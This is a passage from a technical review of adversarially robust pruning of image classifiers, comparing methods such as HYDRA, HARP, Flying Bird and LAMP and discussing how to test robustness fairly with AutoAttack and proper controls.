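On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 subnetwork at 80% sparsity came within 2.1 points of the adversarially trained dense network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and within 2.4 points of its clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, a subnetwork at 95% sparsity had 45.75% accuracy, against 46.39% for the dense network, but results at other sparsities were uneven, with 42.55% at 80% and 45.14% at 70%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, Fu and colleagues found that a quarter of an untrained ResNet101 had higher robust accuracy than an adversarially trained dense ResNet18 of similar size, 40.65% against 37.09%. When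 they required the mask to remove whole channels, they found no subnetwork with decent robustness.

Fu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of the weights is not necessary for robustness. This is a fair reading of their experiments, but the search takes about as much computation as adversarial training because it runs the same kind of attack on every batch.

They also applied the search to trained networks. Subnetworks from adversarially trained weights were the most robust at every sparsity, and those from cleanly trained weights were the least robust, behind even those from random weights. They suggest this is because random noise added to an image shifts the last layer's output much further in a cleanly trained network than in an adversarially trained one. If that's right, clean training creates sensitivities that a mask then has to remove.

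Other groups have struggled to reach these numbers. Piras and colleagues report a shortfall of about 15 points on CIFAR-10, and some individual gaps are larger. Their ResNet18 subnetwork at 90% sparsity had 60.92% clean accuracy and 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 45.30% under attack that Fu and colleagues list. Yet the same code did well on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where a VGG16 subnetwork reached 43.99%.

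Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also ran the official code in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*. At 99% sparsity, they got 31.98% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet18 and 34.95% with a ResNet34. Piras and colleagues independently ran the same method on a ResNet18 at that sparsity and got 15.16%, about 17 points lower. The length of the search may explain part of the gap, since Liu and colleagues trained for 400 epochs on this dataset, but neither group isolated the cause. The method appears fragile, and Fu and colleagues' exact accuracies are less reliable than their general finding.

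The general finding has independent support from Liu and colleagues, whose own version worked better than the official code. They set every weight to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, added a normalisation layer at the end of the network, and let small layers keep a larger share of their weights. A ResNet34 subnetwork with 1% of the weights reached 45.06% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement seems to come from the uneven shares, because their method reached 34.57% when every layer kept the same share.

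Liu and colleagues point out that 45.06% exceeds the 43.26% of their adversarially trained dense ResNet34, but that dense figure is low. Fu and colleagues had 46.39% from a dense ResNet18, a smaller network, and Lee and colleagues had 49.4%. The gap is wider on harder images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a limit of 2/255, the dense network had 53.92% robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, the untrained subnetwork had 33.04% and HYDRA, which trains the weights, had 43.18%.

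Liu and colleagues also examined the masks and found that about 40% of the channels between two consecutive layers of the ResNet34 had lost every weight. A random mask of the same sparsity would almost never empty even one channel. Since all the weights had the same size, the adversarial loss alone must have produced this pattern.

### What weight size learns from adversarial training

A defender of magnitude pruning can object that no one should expect robustness from pruning a cleanly trained network. The proper comparison uses adversarially trained weights, and adversarial training changes their sizes.

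The three-weight classifier supports this objection. With the same noise as before, the best weights under attack are proportional to $(a_j-\epsilon)/v_j$, or zero if $a_j$ is below $\epsilon$. Adversarial training would therefore lower A from 3 to 0, B from 2 to 0.33, and C from 0.5 to 0.375. Ranking these weights by size correctly keeps C if one weight is kept, and B and C if two are kept, because the weights already account for the attack.

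Ranking by size only narrowly favours C over B, however, because C's weight is about an eighth larger. These weights minimise a simple quadratic loss in which the curvature of each weight is the variance of its feature. By the formula $\tfrac12H_{jj}\theta_j^2$, removing B raises the loss by 0.003 and removing C raises it by 0.056, about 17 times as much. If C were slightly noisier, with a variance of 0.95 instead of 0.8, its weight would be 0.32 and ranking by size would keep B, even though C alone would still be right on 62% of attacked inputs and B on only 53%. Adversarial training prevents weights like A from being selected, but ranking by size can still keep the wrong weight when curvatures differ.

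Experiments on real networks give mixed evidence on how much useful information weight sizes hold. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA did better when its search started from the sizes of adversarially trained weights than when it started from random scores, so those sizes must carry useful information. Fu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks contain the most robust subnetworks, but this is weaker support because their search learned the mask, so the result doesn't show whether size in particular matters.

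In *Two is Better than One*, Jung and Song (2025) scored each node in a tiny handwritten-digit classifier by multiplying the absolute weights on the paths from it to the output. The scores differed considerably between a network trained on clean images and one trained on adversarial images. In a network trained on both, the scores were closer to those of the clean-trained network, and some nodes that mattered in both of the other networks looked less important. This suggests that adversarial training on a mixture leaves much of the clean ordering in place, which would be a problem for magnitude pruning. But the evidence is a picture of one network with layers of four, five, six and three nodes, and the ordering also changed when Jung and Song used a different scoring rule. A convincing test would need to compare masks from large networks over several random seeds.

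### What fine-tuning repairs

Pruning methods usually fine-tune the network adversarially after choosing a mask, which can make up for a poor choice. For example, this fine-tuning closed most of the gap between HYDRA and S2AP.

Fine-tuning can only adjust the weights that the mask keeps. In the linear classifier, if the mask keeps B and C, fine-tuning can improve robustness by rebalancing them, because the best balance under attack differs from the best balance on clean inputs. If the mask keeps only A, fine-tuning can't help, because rescaling a single weight changes no predictions and reversing its sign makes the classifier worse on both clean and attacked inputs.

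Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 at 99% sparsity looks more like the second case. HYDRA's learned mask had 66.8% clean and 35.8% robust accuracy before any fine-tuning, while the magnitude mask had only 63.2% and 34.1% after 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. At 90% sparsity, the two methods ended 1.8 points apart in robust accuracy. Either the magnitude mask is much better at that sparsity or fine-tuning repairs most of the damage, and we can't tell which from the final accuracies.

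### Capacity

If a robust network needs more weights than an accurate one, as Mądry and colleagues found for dense networks, pruning would harm the robust network more, however the weights are ranked. Liu and colleagues also report that as a network grows, clean accuracy levels off before robust accuracy does.

Sehwag and colleagues tested sparse networks without any ranking rule. They trained VGG4, a small network with 0.46 million weights, from scratch at several sparsities. At 75% sparsity, its clean accuracy under clean training was 92% of the dense network's, while its robust accuracy under adversarial training was 74% of the dense value for a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 79% for 2/255. Larger networks lost less, though their robust accuracy still fell faster than their clean accuracy. Larger networks also lost less after pruning with HYDRA. At 90% sparsity, WideResNet-28-10 lost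 0.3 points of robust accuracy, while the narrower WideResNet-28-4 lost 1.4 points according to the paper's text and 2.0 according to its results table.

A drop in robust accuracy after magnitude pruning counts against ranking by size only to the extent that a better mask would have lost less. For the VGG16 at 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning reduced robust accuracy from 51.9% to 34.1%, a loss of 17.8 points, while HYDRA's mask lost 10.2. At least 7.6 points of the loss from magnitude pruning are therefore due to the choice of mask, and at most 10.2 are due to reduced capacity.

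The share of the robustness loss due to reduced capacity is probably much smaller, because HARP matched the dense VGG16 under 10-step PGD at this sparsity. HARP learns what fraction of each layer's weights to keep, whereas HYDRA keeps the same fraction in every layer. When Piras and colleagues re-ran HARP and tested it with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, pruning lowered clean accuracy from 80.18% to 79.42% and robust accuracy from 45.09% to 42.02%. Robust accuracy fell by about three points and clean accuracy by less than one, as the capacity argument predicts. Reduced capacity can account for at most those three points in that network, since a better mask might lose less.

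## How to test whether a subnetwork is robust

The choice of attack can decide whether a subnetwork counts as robust. For example, HARP's pruned VGG16 was about as robust as its dense network under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack. A fair test has six steps.

1. Fix the attacker's limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10) before pruning and use it for every network in the comparison.
2. Finish the subnetwork, including any fine-tuning.
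3. Measure clean accuracy on the whole test set.
4. Run AutoAttack on the same images, against the pruned network itself.
5. Repeat the attack over a range of limits and plot robust accuracy against the limit.
6. Do the same for the dense network and the other controls, with several random seeds.

Step 4 specifies the pruned network because adversarial examples built from the dense network's gradients may not fool the subnetwork, which has different gradients. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) gave the attacker full knowledge of the pruned network, including its weights, and built every adversarial example against that network.

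### What each part of AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, testing each one only on images that survived the previous attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because ordinary PGD depends on settings that researchers often choose badly. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models.

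PGD's first weakness is its fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss soon levels off, so a large number of steps doesn't show that an attack is strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step twice the perturbation limit so it can search the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

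PGD's other weakness is the loss it usually maximises, the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is the gradient. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it lowers the second class's probability from about 2% to $e^{-400}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never moves the image and the network looks robust.

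Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-(10-6)/(10-2) = -0.5$, with or without the multiplication by 100.

The four attacks run in this order:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
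2. Auto-PGD on a version of the new loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients.

The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. The second network has near-zero gradients. The third is a k-winners-take-all network, in which each layer passes on only its strongest signals.

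| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Near-zero gradients | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss barely affects the second network, and FAB doesn't fool the third on any image. Combining the attacks also finds more adversarial examples than using any one alone, because they succeed on different images. For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since a stronger attack may still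 exist.

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the first two attacks find nearly all the adversarial examples that the full set finds. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on three such networks. At 8/255, the targeted attack raised the share of images successfully attacked by 1 to 4 percentage points, and FAB and Square together added at most 0.2 points. But on a k-winners-take-all network, Square added about ten points.

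On a WideResNet-28-10, all four attacks took 2,449 seconds per 1,000 images, while the first two took 556. Testing 18 such networks on 10,000 images each would therefore take about 122 hours with all four attacks and 28 hours with the first two. For a study with many controls, a sensible compromise is to run the first two attacks on every network and all four on the networks that the conclusion depends on.

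Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because they thought gradient masking, where gradients mislead the attack, was not an issue for pruned networks. Pruning itself may well not cause gradient masking, but the training around it can. In *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained against the one-step attack FGSM had 89% accuracy under that attack but 0.4% under 20 steps of PGD. Its subnetwork became robust after adversarial training with PGD, so a network that isn't robust can still be useful for finding a mask.

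A subnetwork found with random gates needs its gates fixed at zero or one before the test. Otherwise, the network can classify the same image differently on each run, and a perturbation that causes an error once may fail the next time. For networks that stay random, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step of Auto-PGD and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the class boundary that a little noise makes them fail.

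### Robustness curves

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image $x$, or zero if it already does. A robustness curve plots

$$R(\epsilon) = \text{share of test images with } \epsilon^*(x) > \epsilon ,$$

which starts at clean accuracy when $\epsilon = 0$ and falls as the limit grows. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each point on the curve. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does this at several limits, on 1,024 validation images. With so few images, a robust accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points on 10,000 images.

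Piras and colleagues instead used HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so a single run gives the whole curve. For each network, it tunes its settings on 2,048 images and then attacks the rest. On CIFAR-10, the curves of the three best pruning methods crossed. HARP was the most robust at small limits, Flying Bird was usually ahead only in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA was ahead at larger limits. Testing only at 8/255 would miss these changes in ranking. Of the 26 methods they surveyed, only HYDRA was originally evaluated at several limits.

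A curve of accuracy against perturbation size can also show that an attack is failing. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the most common class. If measured accuracy is well above that, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

Merkle and colleagues chose four limits for each attack, so that the weakest had no effect on the unpruned network and the strongest fooled it on more than half of the images. This avoids comparing networks only at limits where they all succeed or all fail.

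### How much published scores overestimated robustness

Only nine of the 26 methods in Piras and colleagues' survey had been tested with AutoAttack. The other 17 relied mainly on PGD, and three of the 26 evaluations used fewer than ten steps. Some of the methods are older than AutoAttack, which came out in 2020, but even papers that used it often did so for only a few networks and reported PGD results for the rest.

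Piras and colleagues compared published PGD scores with their own AutoAttack results for the same methods. The table shows part of the comparison, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. TwinRep trains each weight as the product of two numbers, which tends to shrink unimportant weights.

| Method | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Re-tested, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
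| TwinRep | 95% | 47.10 | 41.47 | 5.63 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird | 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.93 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird | 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |

Across all 17 comparisons, including those where whole filters were pruned, the score fell by 1.70 to 6.37 points, with an average of 3.9. These differences don't measure the effect of the attack alone, because Piras and colleagues pruned and trained the networks again, and some sparsities don't match. In one case the published network had 93.75% sparsity and the re-tested one 90%, yet the published score was 3.3 points higher.

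Lee and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate because they ran several attacks on the same network. Their VGG-16 with a random mask at 90% sparsity had 46.7% accuracy under FGSM, 43.5% under PGD and 39.7% under AutoAttack. The 3.8-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack is close to the average fall in the benchmark, so the stronger attack could explain most of that average fall.

Re-testing lowers the published scores by amounts that vary by more than four points. Many of the differences between pruning methods are smaller than that, so the published scores are not a reliable way to compare methods. At 95% sparsity, for example, Robust Bird leads TwinRep by 0.43 points in the published scores and by 3.13 points in the re-test.

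Piras and colleagues used AutoAttack for every robustness measurement in their later S2AP experiments, but *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) still relies on the older FGSM and PGD attacks for its claim that an 80%-sparse network is substantially more robust than a dense one with ordinary training.

### Controls needed before crediting the mask

Even an accurate robustness figure doesn't show that the mask deserves the credit. Each control in the table tests a different alternative explanation.

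| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Dense network with the same training recipe | The recipe produced the robustness |
| Random mask with the same layer-wise sparsity | Any sparse network of this shape would do as well |
| Magnitude mask with the same layer-wise sparsity | The gain came from how sparsity is divided among the layers |
| Same mask shuffled within each layer, same weights | The starting weights are good enough for any mask of this shape |
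| Same mask with new random weights | The mask works without its original weights |
| Several seeds | One training run was lucky |
| Sparsity chosen on validation images | The chosen subnetwork happened to suit the test images |

The dense network's best epoch should be chosen the same way as the subnetwork's, since Robust Bird looked better than its dense network at the last epoch but worse at the best one. The dense network also needs to perform well for its architecture, or almost any subnetwork will seem to match it.

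A random mask can match a magnitude mask at one sparsity and do much worse at a higher one, so the controls need to cover the whole range of sparsities. Merkle and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, removing the same share of weights from every layer. At about 94% sparsity, clean accuracy was 86.20% with the random mask and 85.24% with the magnitude mask. At 98.4% sparsity, it was 48.79% with the random mask and 81.77% with the magnitude mask. A study that stopped at 94% would have found no benefit from ranking weights by magnitude.

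A magnitude-pruning control needs the same layer-wise sparsity as the method being tested. Piras and colleagues ran magnitude pruning twice, once with equal sparsity in every layer and once with each layer's sparsity set by LAMP. LAMP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 to 6.9 points. Magnitude pruning with LAMP produced more robust networks than some more complicated methods, but few papers proposing such methods compare them with a simple pruning rule.

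Shuffling a mask within each layer produces a random mask with the same layer-wise sparsity, so the shuffled-mask and random-mask controls differ only in their weights. The shuffled mask keeps the ticket's saved weights, while the random mask usually starts from fresh ones. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) shuffled the masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, three methods that score weights before training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, as it did with new starting weights. The scores were therefore useful only for choosing how many weights each layer should keep. Magnitude pruning after training lost accuracy under the same changes.

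The result also depends on the network. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studied networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. On ResNet18 and VGG11, shuffled masks and new starting weights came close to the accuracy of the tickets IMP had found. Arora and Teuscher also tested a mask that kept the weights their search had scored lowest, and the proper mask did clearly better. All these tests measured clean accuracy, so they don't show whether the choice of individual weights matters more under attack.

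New starting weights are a fair control only if they receive the same treatment as the old ones. Arora and Teuscher regard re-initialisation as meaningless for a ticket rewound to an early training step, because it also discards the early training. A fairer version would train a new dense network for the same number of early steps and then apply the old mask. Evidence is mixed on whether the original weights matter under adversarial training. In *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, tickets had higher clean and robust accuracy than the same masks with new weights, but Pavlitska and colleagues list other studies that reached the opposite conclusion or found fine-tuning better.

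Seeds matter more than usual here because adversarial training of a small network sometimes fails completely. This happened to Ye and colleagues, who ran their smallest network with ten seeds. An average over seeds can hide a mix of successful and failed runs, so a paper should report each run's result, or at least the spread.

Choosing the sparsity on test images inflates the measured robustness. If a 21-round IMP search gives 21 equally robust subnetworks, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point, the best score will be about 0.9 points too high on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the subnetworks are tested on the same images and their errors are correlated. Choosing the sparsity on validation images avoids it.

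### Matched clean accuracy is not enough

A ticket can match the dense network's clean accuracy and still behave differently in use. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) considers a service that accepts a classifier's confident answers and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Kim set the confidence threshold so that the dense network sent about 10% of images to review, then swapped in a sparse network and kept the same threshold.

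A ResNet-18 ticket at 80% sparsity had 94.39% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.53% for the dense network. Replacing the dense network with the ticket changed the accept-or-review decision for 8.47% of the images. If the review rate stayed at 10%, half of the changes would be from review to accept, so about 42% of the images that used to go to a reviewer would now skip review. Tickets changed 7% to 10% of decisions across the settings with small accuracy gaps. A ConvNeXt-Tiny ticket changed 9.69% even though it was more accurate than its dense network.

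Kim also proves that two networks can assign the same label to every image and still disagree on any chosen share of the decisions about whether to send an image to review. This is possible because the label depends on which class has the highest probability, while the review decision depends on how high that probability is. With a threshold of 0.90, a fall in confidence from 0.91 to 0.89 sends an image to review without changing its label.

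Sparsity may not cause these changes, and Kim does not attribute them to sparsity alone. In the same experiment, the ticket's mask with new starting weights changed 8.87% of decisions, and a random mask with equal layer-wise sparsity changed 8.58%. One-shot magnitude pruning changed only 6.92%, perhaps because it stays closer to the trained network. Retraining the dense network with a different seed would show how many of the changes come from retraining.

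### Corruption and attack

Some of Kim's tickets also lost accuracy on corrupted images. A WideResNet-28-2 ticket at 80% sparsity lost 1.17 points on clean images and 3.54 on corrupted ones. In Kim's tables, "RobAcc" means accuracy under corruptions such as noise and blur, not under adversarial attacks.

A corruption is a change made without reference to the network, whereas an attack searches for the change that harms that network most. In a linear classifier with weights $w_j$, moving each feature up or down at random by $\epsilon$ shifts the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. An attacker can lower the margin by $\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. If all $d$ weights have the same size, the attacker's effect is $\sqrt{d}$ times that standard deviation, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values.

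A network can therefore classify corrupted images well and still have no resistance to adversarial attack. Kim's dense ResNet-18 classified 72.42% of corrupted images correctly after ordinary training. The cleanly trained VGG16 that Sehwag and colleagues searched for robust subnetworks had 0% accuracy under PGD.

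## Results on image classifiers

### HYDRA against one-shot magnitude pruning

In 2020 Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same adversarially trained networks with HYDRA and with one-shot magnitude pruning. Both methods removed the same share of weights from every layer and fine-tuned the rest for 100 epochs, so they differed only in the 20 epochs HYDRA used to adjust its mask under attack. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, for WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10. The dense network had 85.6% clean accuracy and 57.2% under PGD.

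| Sparsity | One-shot magnitude pruning | HYDRA | HYDRA's lead under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.8 / 53.8 | 83.7 / 55.2 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 79.3 / 48.8 | 82.7 / 54.2 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 66.6 / 36.1 | 75.6 / 47.3 | 11.2 |

At 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning loses 3.4 points of robust accuracy and HYDRA loses 2.0, so the choice of mask matters little. At 99%, magnitude pruning loses 21.1 points and HYDRA loses 9.9. Magnitude pruning's clean accuracy is also nine points lower than HYDRA's at 99%, so its mask is worse with or without an attack.

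The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where a dense ResNet-50 had 32.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255. HYDRA reached 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%, compared with 19.6% and 9.8% for one-shot magnitude pruning. The mask search took 90 epochs, as long as the original training.

Nearly all of these comparisons used a baseline that pruned in a single step, and a gradual version might have done better. Sehwag and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by running magnitude pruning in 20 steps. Its robust accuracy rose to 19.9% at 95% sparsity but fell to 8.4% at 99%, and HYDRA stayed ahead with one step. The experiment mainly tests the effect of the number of steps. It did not test IMP, because the surviving weights kept their trained values instead of being rewound.

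Plain magnitude pruning is also a fairly weak example of the size-based methods. Ye and colleagues' Robust-ADMM pulls the weights toward a sparse copy before removing the smallest, so the removal does less damage. Using Ye and colleagues' dense VGG16 and their form of adversarial training, Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA beat Robust-ADMM by 0.7, 1.1 and 3.8 points at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. HYDRA beat plain magnitude pruning on VGG16 by 1.8, 3.5 and 7.6 points at the same sparsities, but the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because the second used a different dense network and 500,000 extra training images with machine-made labels. Still, Robust-ADMM seems to close at least half of the gap between plain magnitude pruning and HYDRA.

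### Where weight size was enough

In some of Sehwag and colleagues' experiments, the learned mask had no advantage until the sparsity was extreme. These experiments measured certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a calculation proves that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy therefore can't overstate robustness the way accuracy against a weak attack can. A convolutional network with 2.46 million weights, trained with a method called CROWN-IBP and a limit of 2/255, gave these results on CIFAR-10.

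| Sparsity | One-shot magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 90% | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| 95% | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| 99% | 34.6 | 39.4 |

Up to 95% sparsity, the two masks perform equally well, and both outperform the dense network. This doesn't hold for every certified method. With MixTrain, another such method, magnitude pruning of the same architecture on the SVHN house-number dataset reached only 19.6% clean accuracy at 95% sparsity, while HYDRA reached 74.8%.

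A 2026 experiment on an easier task agrees with the CROWN-IBP results. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel removed the smallest weights across a small network with three convolutional layers in one step, then retrained it adversarially on MNIST. Averaged over five runs, accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.3 was 91.2% for the dense network, 92.3% at 60% sparsity and 89.6% at 80%, with standard deviations of about one point. Clean accuracy stayed at 98.3%. Weight size was clearly a good enough criterion here, but this was not a hard test, because the network still had a fifth of its weights and rounding the pixels undoes much of the attack on MNIST.

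### The re-test under AutoAttack

HYDRA led in 2020, but it was unclear how it would compare with other methods under a stronger attack. The survey by Piras and colleagues re-ran ten methods that remove individual weights and tested every network with AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. It also included plain magnitude pruning, once with equal sparsity in every layer and once with LAMP. The table shows six of these twelve methods for ResNet18.

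| Method | How it chooses weights | Layer-wise sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | size | equal | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | size | set by a formula | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |
| Robust Bird (early tickets) | size | set by network-wide ranking | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 |
| HYDRA | learned scores | equal | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| Flying Bird | size to remove, gradient to restore | adjusted in training | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
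| HARP | learned scores | learned | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |

The difference of 0.01 between Robust Bird and HYDRA at 90% sparsity is far below the sampling error, so it is a tie.

Of the ten methods, only HARP and Flying Bird stayed above 40% at 99% sparsity on both ResNet18 and VGG16. Piras and colleagues suggest that both do well because they optimise how much to prune each layer. They choose individual weights in quite different ways, and Flying Bird removes the smallest ones. HYDRA, which learns its scores through adversarial training but prunes all layers equally, ranks closer to the middle.

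### What LAMP changes

The cleanest evidence for the importance of layer-wise sparsity is the difference between the first two rows. LAMP comes from *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020). It sorts the weights $W$ of a layer from smallest to largest and gives weight $u$ the score

$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{W_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} W_v^2}.$$

The sum covers the weight itself and every larger weight in its layer, which are the weights that would remain when pruning reached it. The method then ranks the scores across the whole network and removes the weights with the lowest scores.

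For example, a network might have two layers of three weights each, with weights 4, 2 and 1 in the first and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. Keeping the three largest weights across the network would remove the entire second layer, which cuts the network in two. The LAMP scores are 1, 0.2 and 0.048 in both layers, because a constant that multiplies a whole layer cancels out of the fraction. Keeping the four weights with the highest LAMP scores therefore leaves the two largest in each layer. This is sensible for a ReLU network, because doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doesn't change its outputs.

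LAMP also protects small layers. If all $n$ weights of a layer had the same size, their scores would be $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac1n$. A cutoff just below one tenth would keep ten weights in a layer of 100 and ten in a layer of 10,000, making the small layer 90% sparse and the large one 99.9%. Real weights differ in size, which makes the effect less extreme. The largest weight in any layer always scores 1, the maximum, so no layer is removed entirely as long as the network keeps at least as many weights as it has layers.

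*Layer-adaptive Structured Pruning Guided by Latency* (2023) extends the idea to whole channels and describes the score as an approximation of how much pruning distorts the output of the whole network. Earlier layers scale the signal that reaches a layer, and later layers scale the error that leaves it.

LAMP keeps the magnitude order of weights within a layer, because a larger weight has a larger numerator and a smaller denominator in its score. The formula uses no training images or attacks. The gain from the first row of the benchmark table to the second (2.5, 2.4 and 6.9 points) therefore comes only from the change in layer-wise sparsity.

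That gain covers 49% to 79% of HYDRA's lead over plain magnitude pruning on ResNet18, depending on the sparsity, and 53% to 69% on VGG16. So a good part of magnitude pruning's deficit comes from forcing the same sparsity on every layer, not from ranking weights by size. The rest of the deficit isn't a clean measure of the ranking rule, because HYDRA still used the same sparsity in every layer while magnitude pruning used LAMP's layer shares. In Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 experiments at 99% sparsity, HYDRA also gained several points when it used LAMP's layer shares.

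LAMP brought magnitude pruning much closer to HYDRA, but HYDRA still led in all six settings, by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

### Size-based methods that match or beat HYDRA

Some methods that choose weights by magnitude outperform HYDRA. In six CIFAR-10 comparisons, Robust Bird clearly beat HYDRA on ResNet18 at 95% sparsity and on VGG16 at 99%, tied with it once, and lost the other three. Flying Bird beat HYDRA in all six.

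Flying Bird, like Robust Bird, comes from Chen and colleagues. Size tells it which weights to remove, but not which removed weights to restore, since they are all zero, so it uses their gradients for that. If a weight at zero has gradient $g_j$, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ would move it to $-\eta g_j$ and change the loss by about

$$g_j \cdot (-\eta g_j) = -\eta\, g_j^2.$$

Restoring the pruned weights with the largest gradients should give the largest immediate drop in adversarial loss. A restored weight is pruned again if it is still small at the next swap.

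Chen and colleagues also tested Flying Bird on WideResNet-34-10, a network wide enough that pruning should be easy. At its best epoch, the dense network had 84.08% clean and 54.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Flying Bird had 83.76% clean and 55.34% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity, and 85.44% and 54.27% at 90%. It did not prevent the decline in robust accuracy after the best epoch. At the last epoch, the dense network had 46.83% robust accuracy and the 90% sparse network had 46.16%.

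TwinRep prepares the weights so that size becomes a better guide. In 2023 Li, Qiu and colleagues, in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, replaced each weight $\theta$ during training with a product $w_1 w_2$ of two trainable numbers, and let weight decay of strength $\lambda$ act on both. With ordinary weight decay, a weight on which the loss pulls only weakly settles at a small value but still does something. For the product, the balance between decay and loss becomes

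$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\right| = \lambda \qquad \text{whenever } \theta \neq 0,$$

and a weight on which the loss pulls less strongly than $\lambda$ shrinks all the way to zero. Real training doesn't settle into this balance, but most products did end up extremely close to zero, and removing them does little harm. After several epochs the method keeps the products with the largest absolute values and trains those to the end.

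Li and colleagues used the same adversarial loss and extra images as the HYDRA networks they compared against. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sparsity | HYDRA | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 42.8 | 42.9 |

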